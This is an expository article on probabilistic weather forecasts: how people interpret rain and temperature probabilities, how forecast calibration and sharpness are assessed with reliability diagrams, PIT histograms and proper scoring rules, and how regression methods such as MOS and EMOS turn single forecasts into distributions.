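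The Met Office tried to reach a wider public with an online Weather Game, in which more than 8,000 people decided when and where to sell ice cream. Players who saw a probability of rain scored better on average than those who didn't. Those who saw only a weather symbol did worst and overestimated the chance of rain. The organisers recruited through social media, so the players weren't a random sample either, but the result is some evidence that probabilities help people other than students.

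### What people misread

A "30% chance of rain" means that it rains at the stated place during the stated period on 30% of the occasions when that forecast is given. Some people think it means rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time, and others think it means that 30% of meteorologists expect rain. In the surveys Mylne collects, 19% of respondents across the United States chose the right meaning, compared with 39% in a small sample from Oregon, about 65% in New York and 79% in Australia. Only 55% of Australian forecasters chose it.

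These figures partly reflect how the researchers worded the answers. When the correct option was that 30% of simulations predict rain in the area, the vast majority chose it. Some misreadings are also fairly harmless. Someone who expects rain over 30% of the area should still put the chance of rain at their own house at about 30%. But someone who expects rain for 30% of the day thinks rain is certain, and may cancel a picnic that had a 70% chance of staying dry. In one experiment, also stating the chance of no rain reduced such mistakes.

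Intervals have a similar problem. A forecast of "−2°C to 4°C" for tonight's minimum gives likely values for one temperature, but it looks just like the daily low-to-high range that forecasts often print. A grower who reads it that way will think frost is certain. Labelling the range "coldest temperature tonight: probably between −2°C and 4°C" makes this misreading less likely. Even people who know which temperature the interval describes may not know which values inside it are more likely. Ripberger and colleagues cite a study in which a significant proportion of the public was unsure.

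People can also treat any probability below one half as a "no", which would be costly for a grower whose cut-off is 10%. In LeClerc's game, students who described a personal cut-off gave an average of 31% when they saw probabilities and 27 days in 100 when they saw frequencies. Both averages were below 50% but above the 17% cut-off that would have saved them the most. Some students may have understood the number but preferred to gamble, as people often do when choosing between a certain loss and a possible larger one.

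Schulze, Popovic and Fleischhut (2022) suggest in *How to communicate uncertainty in weather warnings to the public?* that the difficulty for people is judging whether a probability is high for a warning. People responded better to low-probability warnings after learning how low the probability typically is when weather services issue a warning.

### Numbers, words and charts

Roulston and colleagues' second group did well with a standard error and no probability of freezing. This is convenient for forecasters because a range can serve users with different critical temperatures, while a probability of freezing helps only those who care about freezing. *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty* (Roulston and Kaplan, 2009) tested ranges in five-day temperature forecasts with 153 students, who earned 50 pence if they picked a statement about the temperature that came true. Students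 who saw ranges chose the more probable of two statements 85.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for those who saw single temperatures.

In a later, similar experiment, Marimo and colleagues showed some students the ranges in a table and others in a chart. The chart users decided faster but slightly less accurately, though the difference in accuracy could have been chance. Studies of more elaborate charts have had mixed results. The most complex temperature display in the Weather Game led to the most correct decisions, but participants in focus groups and interviews for the Met Office found unfamiliar graphics confusing and preferred a weather symbol with "chance of" and a percentage.

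Percentages ("10%") and frequencies ("1 in 10") seem to work about equally well. The small advantage of frequencies in LeClerc's table wasn't statistically significant, and results in the wider literature are mixed. Many people find frequencies long-winded.

Words are less precise than numbers. People tend to interpret a "slight chance" of showers as 1–5% but a "slight chance" of a hurricane as 10–15%. Dhami and Mandel note in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that forecasters and others who communicate uncertainty still prefer words, and that official lists assigning a range of probabilities to each word don't remove the imprecision. Mylne's review recommends printing the number beside the word, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance)". The choice of format may matter less for warnings, since Schulze and colleagues found that people responded to them the same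 way whether the probability was in words or numbers.

### The case for a single number or an instruction

Most people look at a forecast for a few seconds, and the Met Office's surveys regularly find that they want it to be quick and simple. Officials can want simplicity just as much. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information." Someone with minutes to decide whether to close a floodgate can't study 61 possible storm tracks.

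Many people also can't or won't do the arithmetic. Of the 155 students in LeClerc's experiment who saw a probability or frequency, only two described a strategy of comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Some students received advice from a computer, which made this comparison for them. Anyone who followed the advice every night would have made the best possible decisions, while students with numbers fell more than $200 a night short of the best possible result. An instruction can therefore be better than a probability if the adviser knows the user's costs and the user follows the instruction.

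On average, LeClerc's students followed the computer's advice for three nights and then gave up on it. Among the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, the computer recommended salting on 42, and on 25 of those it didn't freeze. Good advice produces many false alarms when the cut-off is 17%, but the students probably saw them as a sign that the advice was unreliable. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the arithmetic to one group and the long-run benefit to another, and neither explanation improved average decisions or trust. Advice did reduce mistakes on nights close to the cut-off, from 41% to 35%.

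People resist real instructions too, so a clear order isn't enough to make everyone act as intended. When Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with the forecast, so this isn't evidence that a probability would have persuaded them to leave.

People allow for uncertainty even when a forecast leaves it out. The students who saw only a temperature most often chose 34°F as their limit for salting, rather than the freezing point of 32°F, because they had guessed a margin of error. Such guesses can be poor, as they were for the players who opened the gate at 3.81 m. Giving everyone the same instruction also treats their costs as equal, but the two growers had different heating bills.

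Forecasters can provide both advice and a probability. In LeClerc's third experiment, students who received both had an expected cost of $1,034 a night, against $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc favours this combination, but no group in that experiment saw the probability without the advice, so the advice may have added nothing. In an experiment on the Met Office's colour-coded warnings, people made better decisions when they saw the likelihood and expected impact as well as the colour, though they paid more attention to the colour. Mylne proposes keeping the main forecast simple and letting people open the details. This suits people in a hurry, but the details help only those who open them.

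### Outside the laboratory

Roulston and colleagues drew each night's temperature from the same distribution they used to calculate the probabilities, so their forecasts were perfectly calibrated. LeClerc's forecasts were also reliable by design, but real ones may not be. Participants in the experiments also made months' worth of decisions in a single session and learned the outcome after every choice. A family deciding whether to flee a hurricane may face that choice once in ten years, with far more than a few dollars at stake. At the other extreme, Recht doubts that the precise meaning of a chance of rain much affects most people's lives.

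Professionals also differ from students because they may have training, written procedures and colleagues to consult, and may have to justify a false alarm to the public. Ramos and colleagues cite interviews from 2010 showing that only three of 24 European flood forecasting centres had their own fully operational probabilistic system, so many experienced forecasters had little practice with one. Hamill (2026), in *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast*, still describes the use of probabilities by forecasters and emergency managers as an active area of research.

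Most of this evidence also comes from rich countries. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025) surveyed reviews of risk communication and found that most concerned health, with a bias towards studies from North America and Europe. Experiments with American students are a weak guide to how the 38 million Indian farmers who received monsoon probabilities in 2025 would use them.

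## How do we tell whether a forecast distribution is good?

Judging whether forecast distributions are good requires many forecasts, each paired with its outcome. A single night isn't enough, because if a forecast gave frost a 25% chance and frost occurred, 25% may still have been exactly the right probability.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) set the aim that later work commonly adopts, to make forecast distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Measuring calibration requires both forecasts and outcomes, but sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a temperature range of 3°C is sharper than one of 10°C whatever the actual temperature. Among calibrated forecasts, sharper ones give users more information. Calibration has to come first because anyone can produce sharp forecasts by claiming an error of a tenth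 of a degree every night.

### Reliability diagrams

For a yes-or-no event such as frost, forecasters check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort past forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, they plot the share of times the event happened against the average stated probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the forecasts implied. If the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, the forecasts were overconfident, with too many events after low probabilities and too few after high ones.

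A reliability diagram can change a lot with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one-day-ahead rain probabilities for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. For one set of forecasts, 9, 10 and 11 equal bins gave drastically different diagrams. They instead let the data choose the bins, assuming that a higher stated probability should never go with a lower frequency of rain. They sort the forecasts by probability and merge neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises. For ECMWF's raw ensemble, one of the resulting groups covers forecasts from 17% to 38%, and it rained on 12.5% of those days. Another covers forecasts from 40% to 81%, and it rained on 48.1% of those days.

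That summer's data covered only 86 days, and even perfectly calibrated forecasts would deviate from the diagonal in so small a sample. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore simulate outcomes as if the stated probabilities were right, and draw a band around the diagonal to show how much deviation to expect from chance.

### PIT histograms

A reliability diagram covers one event at a time. To check whole distributions, forecasters use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome. If the forecast for a night's low is normal with a mean of 2°C and a standard deviation of 3°C, and the actual low is −1°C, the PIT is 0.16, because the forecast gave a 16% chance of −1°C or lower. With a standard deviation of 1°C, the PIT would be 0.001.

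When the distributions are right, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 0.1 quantile, another tenth between the 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles, and so on. A histogram of many PIT values should therefore be flat. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, show what happens when they are wrong, using 100,000 simulated outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

- Forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.75 are too narrow and give a U-shape. About 34% of outcomes land in the two outermost tenths, which should hold 20%.
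- Forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 are too wide and give a hump in the middle. The outermost tenths hold only about 1%.
- Forecasts with a mean of 0.5 are too high and give a downward slope. About 22% of outcomes land in the lowest tenth and 4% in the highest.

A U-shape can come from forecasts that are too narrow, or from forecasts that have the right width every day but are centered 1°C too warm on half the days and 1°C too cold on the rest.

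The histogram tests more of the distribution than a single interval does. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 two-hour wind forecasts for a site on the Oregon–Washington border. For one statistical method, the 90% intervals held 90.4% of outcomes, close to the target, but the 50% intervals held 55.6%, which is too many.

The PIT needs an adjustment for rain, because the forecast CDF jumps at zero. If the forecast gives a 60% chance of a dry day and the day is dry, the forecaster draws the PIT value at random between 0 and 0.6. The equivalent for ensembles is the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation ranks lowest, second lowest and so on among the members.

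### Four forecasters with flat histograms

A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is good, as Gneiting and colleagues show with a simulation of 10,000 days. Each day has a number μ, drawn from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The day's outcome is then drawn from N(μ, 1), so μ represents everything a forecaster could know in advance.

The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1). The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues N(0, 2) every day, which is the distribution of outcomes over all days. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and the same distribution shifted up or down by 1 at random. Hamill's forecaster, named after a meteorologist who gave a similar example in 2001, picks at random each day among a distribution that is 0.5 too high, one that is 0.5 too low and one that is too wide.

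| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

All four PIT histograms are essentially flat. The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel because its upward-shifted forecasts produce too many low PIT values and its downward-shifted ones produce an equal excess of high values. Hamill's forecaster isn't quite calibrated, but the departure is too small to see in the histogram. The four forecasters differ in the width of their distributions, and the ideal forecaster is the sharpest.

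Gneiting and colleagues construct a case in which forecasts have a flat PIT histogram even though their variances are smaller, on average, than those of the true distributions. Choosing the sharpest forecaster among those with flat histograms can therefore select the wrong one, so the rule "sharpest subject to calibration" needs a stricter kind of calibration.

### From average calibration to calibration given the whole forecast

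*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) sets out how the many kinds of calibration relate. The weakest kinds hold only on average over all outcomes. *Marginal calibration* means that, for any threshold, the average forecast probability of staying at or below it equals the overall frequency. If frost occurs on 14% of nights, the stated probabilities of frost should average 14%. This test is very easy to pass. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, a forecaster who issues N(−μ, 1) predicts warmth when cold is coming and vice versa, yet is marginally calibrated, because the forecasts together have the same distribution as the outcomes.

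A flat PIT histogram shows *probabilistic calibration*, which is also an average property and ensures that intervals contain the right share of outcomes. Neither marginal nor probabilistic calibration implies the other. The forecaster with the reversed sign is marginally calibrated but fails the PIT test. The unfocused forecaster passes the PIT test but lacks marginal calibration, because the forecasts taken together are more spread out than the outcomes.

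*Threshold calibration* is stricter. Frost should occur on 20% of the nights when its forecast probability is 20%, and the same should hold for every other probability and temperature threshold. Checking this requires a reliability diagram for each threshold. The matching condition for quantiles requires, for example, that the temperature stay at or below 6°C on 90% of the nights when the forecast 0.9 quantile is 6°C.

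The strictest kind is *auto-calibration*, which conditions on the whole forecast. Whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes that follow should have exactly that distribution. An example from Resin and colleagues shows how this differs from threshold calibration. It has six equally common forecasts for three ordered outcomes, which could be a cold, mild or warm day. Two of the six give a 40% chance of cold:

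| Forecast (cold, mild, warm) | What follows (cold, mild, warm) |
|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 20%, 20%, 60% |

Cold follows these two forecasts 40% of the time on average, so the 40% passes the threshold test, as do all the other probabilities in the example. But a user who looked at the whole forecast could learn that when the stated probability is 40%, the chance of cold is sometimes 60% and sometimes 20%.

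Auto-calibration implies threshold calibration, which implies marginal calibration. Auto-calibration also implies a flat PIT histogram. It rules out the misleadingly narrow forecasts described above, because if outcomes follow the stated distributions, a forecaster with less information than nature can't have a smaller average variance than nature does. For yes-or-no events, probabilistic, threshold and auto-calibration are the same, so one reliability diagram is enough to check all three.

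For a quantity such as temperature, auto-calibration is very hard to check because a forecaster may never issue exactly the same distribution twice. The usual compromise, according to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), is to look for particular failures that would rule out auto-calibration. Wessel and Allen (2026) warn in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* that average calibration doesn't make individual forecasts reliable and can hide faults in forecasts of extremes. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) notes that forecasts meeting stricter calibration standards generally get better scores.

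Even auto-calibration doesn't make a forecast informative. The climatological forecaster has it, because outcomes over all days do follow N(0, 2).

### Proper scoring rules

Diagrams also may not show which of two forecasts is better. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) compared weather forecasting systems and found that the diagrams alone did not show which of two was better overall. A scoring rule settles such comparisons by giving each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The system with the lowest average penalty over the same cases ranks best.

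The rule should be *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the lowest penalty they can expect by stating what they believe. The oldest common example is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event,

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

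Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero when p = q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. The plain error |p − y| isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. With q = 0.3, a forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 for reporting 0.

The quantile score penalizes a forecast x of the α quantile by α(y − x) if the outcome y is above x, and by (1 − α)(x − y) otherwise. The wind-farm owner faced the same kind of penalty, with α as the loss per MWh of surplus and 1 − α as the loss per MWh of shortfall. As in that example, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the α quantile of the distribution they believe.

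The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where y is the observed outcome and f is the forecast's probability density, the slope of its CDF. If a forecaster believes g but issues f, the expected penalty increases by the average of log(g/f) over outcomes drawn from g. This average is never negative, and it is zero only when f and g agree.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole CDF:

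CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the integrand is the Brier score for the event "at or below z". Since honesty minimises every one of these Brier scores, it minimises their total as well. The CRPS is also twice the quantile score integrated over all α, as *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) states. Some papers omit the factor of two, but without it a point forecast would score half its absolute error instead of all of it.

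In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the average CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused and 0.78 for the climatological. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking.

### Scoring a cold night

There is a more convenient form of the CRPS for calculation:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here E means the average, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second reduces the penalty for forecasts with a wider spread. For an ensemble, the members serve as the draws.

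On a night when the temperature falls to −1°C, the two terms for a forecast of N(2, 1²), with mean 2°C and standard deviation 1°C, are 3.00 and 0.56, so the CRPS is 2.44°C. For N(2, 3²) they are 3.50 and 1.69, which gives 1.81°C. A bare forecast of 2°C has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error, 3°C. The last two columns of the table give the expected CRPS over many of the orchard's settled nights, when the true standard deviation is 1°C, and unsettled nights, when it is 3°C.

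| Forecast | CRPS when the outcome is −1°C | Average, settled nights | Average, unsettled nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1²) | 2.44 | 0.56 | 1.96 |
| N(2, 3²) | 1.81 | 0.83 | 1.69 |
| 2°C only | 3.00 | 0.80 | 2.39 |

The wide forecast scores best on this one night, but if the temperature had been exactly 2°C it would have scored worst, with 0.70 against 0.23 for the narrow forecast and 0 for the bare value. Over many nights, the right distribution has the best average score on each kind of night. On settled nights the bare value scores better than the wide forecast, so adding a badly wrong distribution to a number doesn't improve the score.

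The logarithmic score penalizes surprises much more severely than the CRPS. If the temperature falls to −3°C instead of −1°C, the CRPS of the narrow forecast rises from 2.4 to 4.4, but its logarithmic score rises from 5.4 to 13.4. A forecaster who wants never to call a possible event nearly impossible may want that severity, but a few cases can then dominate the average. The logarithmic score also needs a density, which an ensemble doesn't directly provide. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that a density estimated from the members can be fragile when the outcome falls in the tails. Meteorologists mostly use the CRPS, which works for both ensembles and point forecasts and is in the same unit as the outcome.

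### Splitting a score into three parts

An average score doesn't show why one forecast beats another. In 1973 Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose a forecaster states the probability z_j on n_j of n occasions, the event follows on a share o_j of them, and its overall frequency is ō. Then

average Brier score = (1/n) Σ n_j (o_j − z_j)² − (1/n) Σ n_j (o_j − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

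The first part of the penalty measures miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The second part, resolution, lowers the penalty, and it is larger when the forecasts separate occasions when the event is more frequent from those when it is less frequent. The third is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can't change.

In the orchard, frost follows a 2°C forecast on 2.3% of settled nights and 25.2% of unsettled ones. The two kinds of night are equally common, so the uncertainty is 0.119. A forecaster who states the right probability each night has no miscalibration and a resolution of 0.013, so the Brier score is about 0.105. One who always states the overall frequency of 13.8% has neither miscalibration nor resolution, and scores 0.119. One who always says 2.3% has a miscalibration of 0.013 and no resolution, and scores 0.132. This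 last forecaster is very sharp despite having no resolution, so the two properties are different.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use their data-driven bins to split the scores for Niamey in the same way:

| Rain forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
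| Ensemble after postprocessing | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical forecast from past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The raw ensemble separates wet days from dry ones better than climatology, but its poor calibration more than cancels the advantage. Small differences mean little with 86 days. Estimating the bins from the same days tends to make miscalibration and resolution look too large.

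The CRPS splits in the same way, but the size of each part depends on which kind of calibration is the standard. Auto-calibration doesn't work as the standard when no two forecast distributions in the data are identical, because the recalibrated forecast for each day is then that day's outcome. That forecast has a CRPS of zero, so the entire original score counts as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, instead recalibrate under the assumption that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. For ECMWF's one-day rain forecasts at Frankfurt airport, the CRPS of 0.75 mm consists of 0.34 for miscalibration, minus 0.80 for resolution, plus 1.21 for uncertainty. Recalibrating one threshold at a time gives a miscalibration of only 0.16. At Frankfurt and three other cities, scores worsened as the lead time increased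 from one to five days because resolution declined.

### Skill scores and their baselines

A CRPS of 0.75 mm may be good in a rainy city and poor in a desert. To allow for this, forecasters often report a skill score, the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement that a perfect forecast would make. When a perfect forecast scores zero, as with the Brier score and CRPS, this is

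skill = 1 − (score of the forecast) / (score of the reference).

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse than the reference. If the reference is the overall frequency, the skill equals resolution minus miscalibration, all divided by uncertainty. The orchard's correct frost probabilities have a skill of 11%. The same probabilities gave the first grower 45% of the savings from perfect foresight, so a forecast with a modest skill score can still greatly benefit a particular user.

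How good a forecast looks can depend on the reference it is compared with. At Niamey, the postprocessed forecasts had a skill of 13% relative to the raw ensemble, 5% relative to the overall frequency of rain that summer, and only 1% relative to climatology. The raw ensemble's skill relative to the overall frequency was −9%.

As in the monsoon example, a weak reference can also give a forecaster credit for what everyone already knows. Suppose frost occurs on 30% of winter nights and never in summer, and the two seasons are equally long. A forecaster who always gives the frequency for the season has a Brier score of 0.105, while the year-round frequency of 15% scores 0.1275. The forecaster therefore appears to have 18% skill despite knowing nothing about tomorrow's weather except the season. That skill falls to zero when the reference is a climatology for the right place and season.

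Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen add that a skill score can be improper even when the score it is based on is proper. The problem is clearest when skill is calculated for each forecast separately and then averaged. If the reference forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, an error on a dry day counts far more than one on a wet day, because it is divided by the reference's penalty, which is small when the day is dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% would then get the best expected skill by stating about 0.5%. Averaging the scores over many cases before dividing largely removes this incentive, because no single outcome then has much effect on the denominator.

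## How does regression turn one forecast value into a distribution?

The simplest method, which Landry and colleagues used as a baseline, corrects the forecast for its average past error and puts a normal distribution around the result. If a model has been 1°C too warm on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 2°C, a forecast of 3°C becomes N(2, 2²). Freezing is one standard deviation below the mean, so the probability of frost is 15.9%. Meteorologists call this dressing the forecast. They developed it mostly for ensembles, but Gneiting (2014), in *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*, points out that a single run is an ensemble with one member.

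Dressing can use past errors directly instead of a bell curve. A forecaster with 200 past errors can subtract each one from the new forecast and use the 200 results as the distribution. This keeps any lopsidedness in the errors, but it gives no probability to an error larger than those in the archive.

Both versions assume that tonight's error comes from the same distribution as all past errors, whatever temperature the model forecasts. If the model is 1°C too warm on average but 3°C too warm on the coldest nights, the dressed forecast will understate the risk of frost on those nights. If some nights are more predictable than others, the distribution will be too wide on the predictable nights and too narrow on the rest.

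### Regression and model output statistics

Linear regression lets the correction depend on the forecast. The forecaster fits a straight line to past pairs of forecasts and outcomes,

Y = a + bX + error,

choosing a and b to make the squared errors as small as possible. The forecast distribution for a new value x is then N(a + bx, s²), where s² is the average squared error left over after fitting. Dressing is the special case in which b equals 1.

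The slope can change the probability of frost a lot. Suppose the station's lows at this time of year average 5°C with a standard deviation of 4°C, and the forecast is the actual low plus 1°C plus an error that is independent of the low and has a standard deviation of 2°C. The model is still 1°C too warm on average, and its errors still have a standard deviation of 2°C. But a forecast of 3°C is well below the model's average of 6°C, and some of that difference is probably error. Regression allows for this with a slope of 0.8. The forecast becomes N(2.6, 1.8²), and the probability of frost falls to 7.3%, less than half of what dressing gives. Dressing would be right only if the errors were unrelated to the forecast, but here they tend to be lower when the forecast is lower.

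Regression also adjusts the distribution for the loss of skill at longer lead times. If r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the residual variance is about (1 − r²) times the climatological variance. With a climatological standard deviation of 4°C, the forecast distribution has a standard deviation of 1.7°C when r is 0.9 and 3.5°C when r is 0.5. When r is zero, the slope is also zero, and the forecast distribution is the same as the climatological one.

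Model output statistics (MOS) applies this idea with many predictors from the model. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined it in a December 1972 paper. That January, according to Dallavalle (2020), a MOS product for the probability of rain had already replaced one that US forecasters made by judgement. Because the equations relate model output to local observations, they can also predict things the model doesn't compute, such as visibility. MOS is the "gold standard" of postprocessing under ideal circumstances, according to class notes from the University of Maryland.

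Glahn, Peroutka and colleagues, in *MOS Uncertainty Estimates in an Ensemble Framework*, tested how well MOS provides whole distributions. They used two cool seasons of forecasts to fit equations for 1,650 US stations. A screening procedure added predictors one at a time, based on how much additional variation in temperature each explained. For overnight lows, it often selected the model's temperature, dew point and humidity at several hours.

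With one predictor and n past cases, the variance of a new forecast is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the average past forecast. The last two terms allow for error in the fitted line, which is less certain far from the average. They are usually small. With 50 past cases and a forecast two standard deviations from the average, they widen the distribution by about 5%.

Equations based on a single run gave nearly flat PIT histograms two, five and seven days ahead. The share of outcomes below each forecast quantile was generally within 0.03 of the stated probability, while for the raw ensemble the gap exceeded 0.45 in places. Glahn and colleagues tested the equations on the same two seasons used to fit them, which is an easier test than new data. The results still suggest that a normal distribution with a regression-based mean describes temperature reasonably well on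 average over many stations and days.

Weather services were slow to use the leftover variance from regression. Gneiting's survey of ECMWF's member states, based mostly on reports from 2012, found that most of those that postprocessed their forecasts corrected only the single value. The same calculation gave them this variance, so they could have produced a basic forecast distribution with little extra work.

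A straight line will be wrong if the true relation bends. At a valley station, for example, the model may be much too warm on clear nights but about right on cloudy ones, so a line based on temperature alone would be too warm on clear nights and too cold on cloudy ones. Adding the model's cloud cover as a predictor would help, but the forecaster has to think of it, and each added predictor requires more past cases.

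### Letting the spread vary

Ordinary regression gives every night's forecast the same standard deviation. In the orchard example, the errors had a standard deviation of 1°C on settled nights and 3°C on unsettled ones. Pooling equal numbers of each gives a standard deviation of 2.2°C, so a forecast of 2°C would come with an 18.6% chance of frost on any night. The correct chance is 2.3% on settled nights and 25.2% on unsettled ones. The pooled figure is also higher than the average of those two, 13.8%, because a mixture of narrow and wide errors doesn't have a normal distribution.

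The remedy is a second equation, for the variance. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced the best-known version for ensembles. For members X₁, …, Xₘ with variance S², the forecast distribution is

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²).

This method is called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) or nonhomogeneous regression. "Nonhomogeneous" means the error variance differs between cases. If the ensemble's spread is unrelated to the size of the errors, the fitted d is close to zero and the method becomes ordinary regression. This mostly happened when Gneiting and colleagues forecast air pressure in the Pacific Northwest.

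A single run has no S², but other predictors can take its place:

mean = a + bx  
log(standard deviation) = c + dz.

The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive. In the orchard, z could be 0 on settled nights and 1 on unsettled ones. With c = 0 and d = 1.1, the equation gives standard deviations of 1°C and 3°C. The forecaster would have to classify the nights from other output of the same run, such as wind and pressure fields.

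Season, lead time and station can also affect the spread. In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) put the sine and cosine of the day of the year into the equation for the mean, so that the correction changes smoothly through the seasons. The same terms can go into the equation for the spread. They fitted a separate model for each station and lead time, which allows the errors to differ between them but leaves less data for each fit. Pooling stations gives each fit more data, but predictors such as elevation then have to account for the differences between stations.

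Another way to account for seasonal changes is to refit the equations on recent days only. Gneiting and colleagues tried windows of 19 to 62 days for their pressure forecasts and chose 40. As the window lengthened, errors fell sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then rose slowly, probably because the older cases came from a different part of the season.

None of these predictors responds to a particular day's uncertainty as an ensemble can. A season or weather type describes how hard a group of days is to forecast on average, so an unusually unpredictable day gets the same spread as the others in its group. Estimating a spread also takes more data than estimating a mean, and a forecaster who tries twenty predictors on fifty nights will probably find one that, by chance, seems to work. Neural networks make such chance findings more likely because they replace these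 simple equations with more flexible functions.

### Fitting by likelihood or by CRPS

Statisticians usually choose the coefficients that give the past outcomes the highest probability density, a method called maximum likelihood. This is the same as minimising the average logarithmic score on the past data. Gneiting and colleagues minimised the average CRPS instead.

Maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation differ mainly in how they treat large errors. Suppose 99 of every 100 past errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the other error is 10°C. With the mean fixed at zero, maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 2.23°C and minimum CRPS gives 2.04°C. Maximum likelihood widens every forecast so that the 10°C error is less improbable.

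Gneiting and colleagues saw a similar difference in two-day temperature forecasts:

| Fitted by | Average CRPS | Outcomes inside the 66.7% interval | Average width of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.615 | 72.7% | 5.92 degrees |
| Minimum CRPS | 1.606 | 68.6% | 5.43 degrees |

Minimum CRPS gave narrower intervals with more accurate coverage than maximum likelihood, and many meteorologists adopted it. But it improved the CRPS by less than 1%, and Gebetsberger and colleagues showed that the difference in widths can come from assuming the wrong distribution. They fitted temperature forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe. With a normal distribution, maximum likelihood made the forecasts too wide in the middle, while minimum CRPS made them sharper but left too many outcomes in the tails. With a Student's t distribution, which can have heavier tails, the two methods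 gave almost the same forecasts at an Alpine station where they had disagreed under the normal distribution.

Gebetsberger and colleagues simulated data from a known heavy-tailed distribution a thousand times. When they fitted the right shape, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and likelihood was slightly more precise. A forecaster can therefore fit the model with both methods and treat a clear disagreement as a sign that the assumed shape is wrong. Switching to heavier tails doesn't always fix the problem, though. For forecasts 18 hours ahead, the Student's t tails were too heavy, and a logistic distribution, whose tails are only somewhat heavier than normal, was better calibrated.

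### Why rain needs another shape

A normal distribution with a mean of 4 mm and a standard deviation of 6 mm gives a 25% chance of negative rainfall. It also gives no probability to exactly zero, which is the most common amount in many places. Rain amounts have a long upper tail, and forecast errors tend to be larger for heavy rain than for light rain.

One solution is to forecast events instead of amounts. The forecaster codes each past day as 1 if rain exceeded a threshold and 0 if it didn't, then uses regression to predict that number. The US weather service did this with ordinary linear regression for years. Glahn and colleagues report that the probabilities were reliable, but some fell below 0 or above 1 and forecasters had to cut them off. Logistic regression avoids this by using an S-shaped curve:

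P(Y > q | x) = e^(α + βx) / (1 + e^(α + βx)).

Stockdale (2024) explains in *Post-Processing of Ensemble Forecasts* that the first coefficient shifts the curve sideways to correct bias, and the second sets its steepness. A steeper curve gives more probabilities near 0 and 1. The method assumes that each extra millimetre of forecast rain multiplies the odds of the event by the same factor. If this is not true, the probabilities can be right on average but wrong for particular forecasts.

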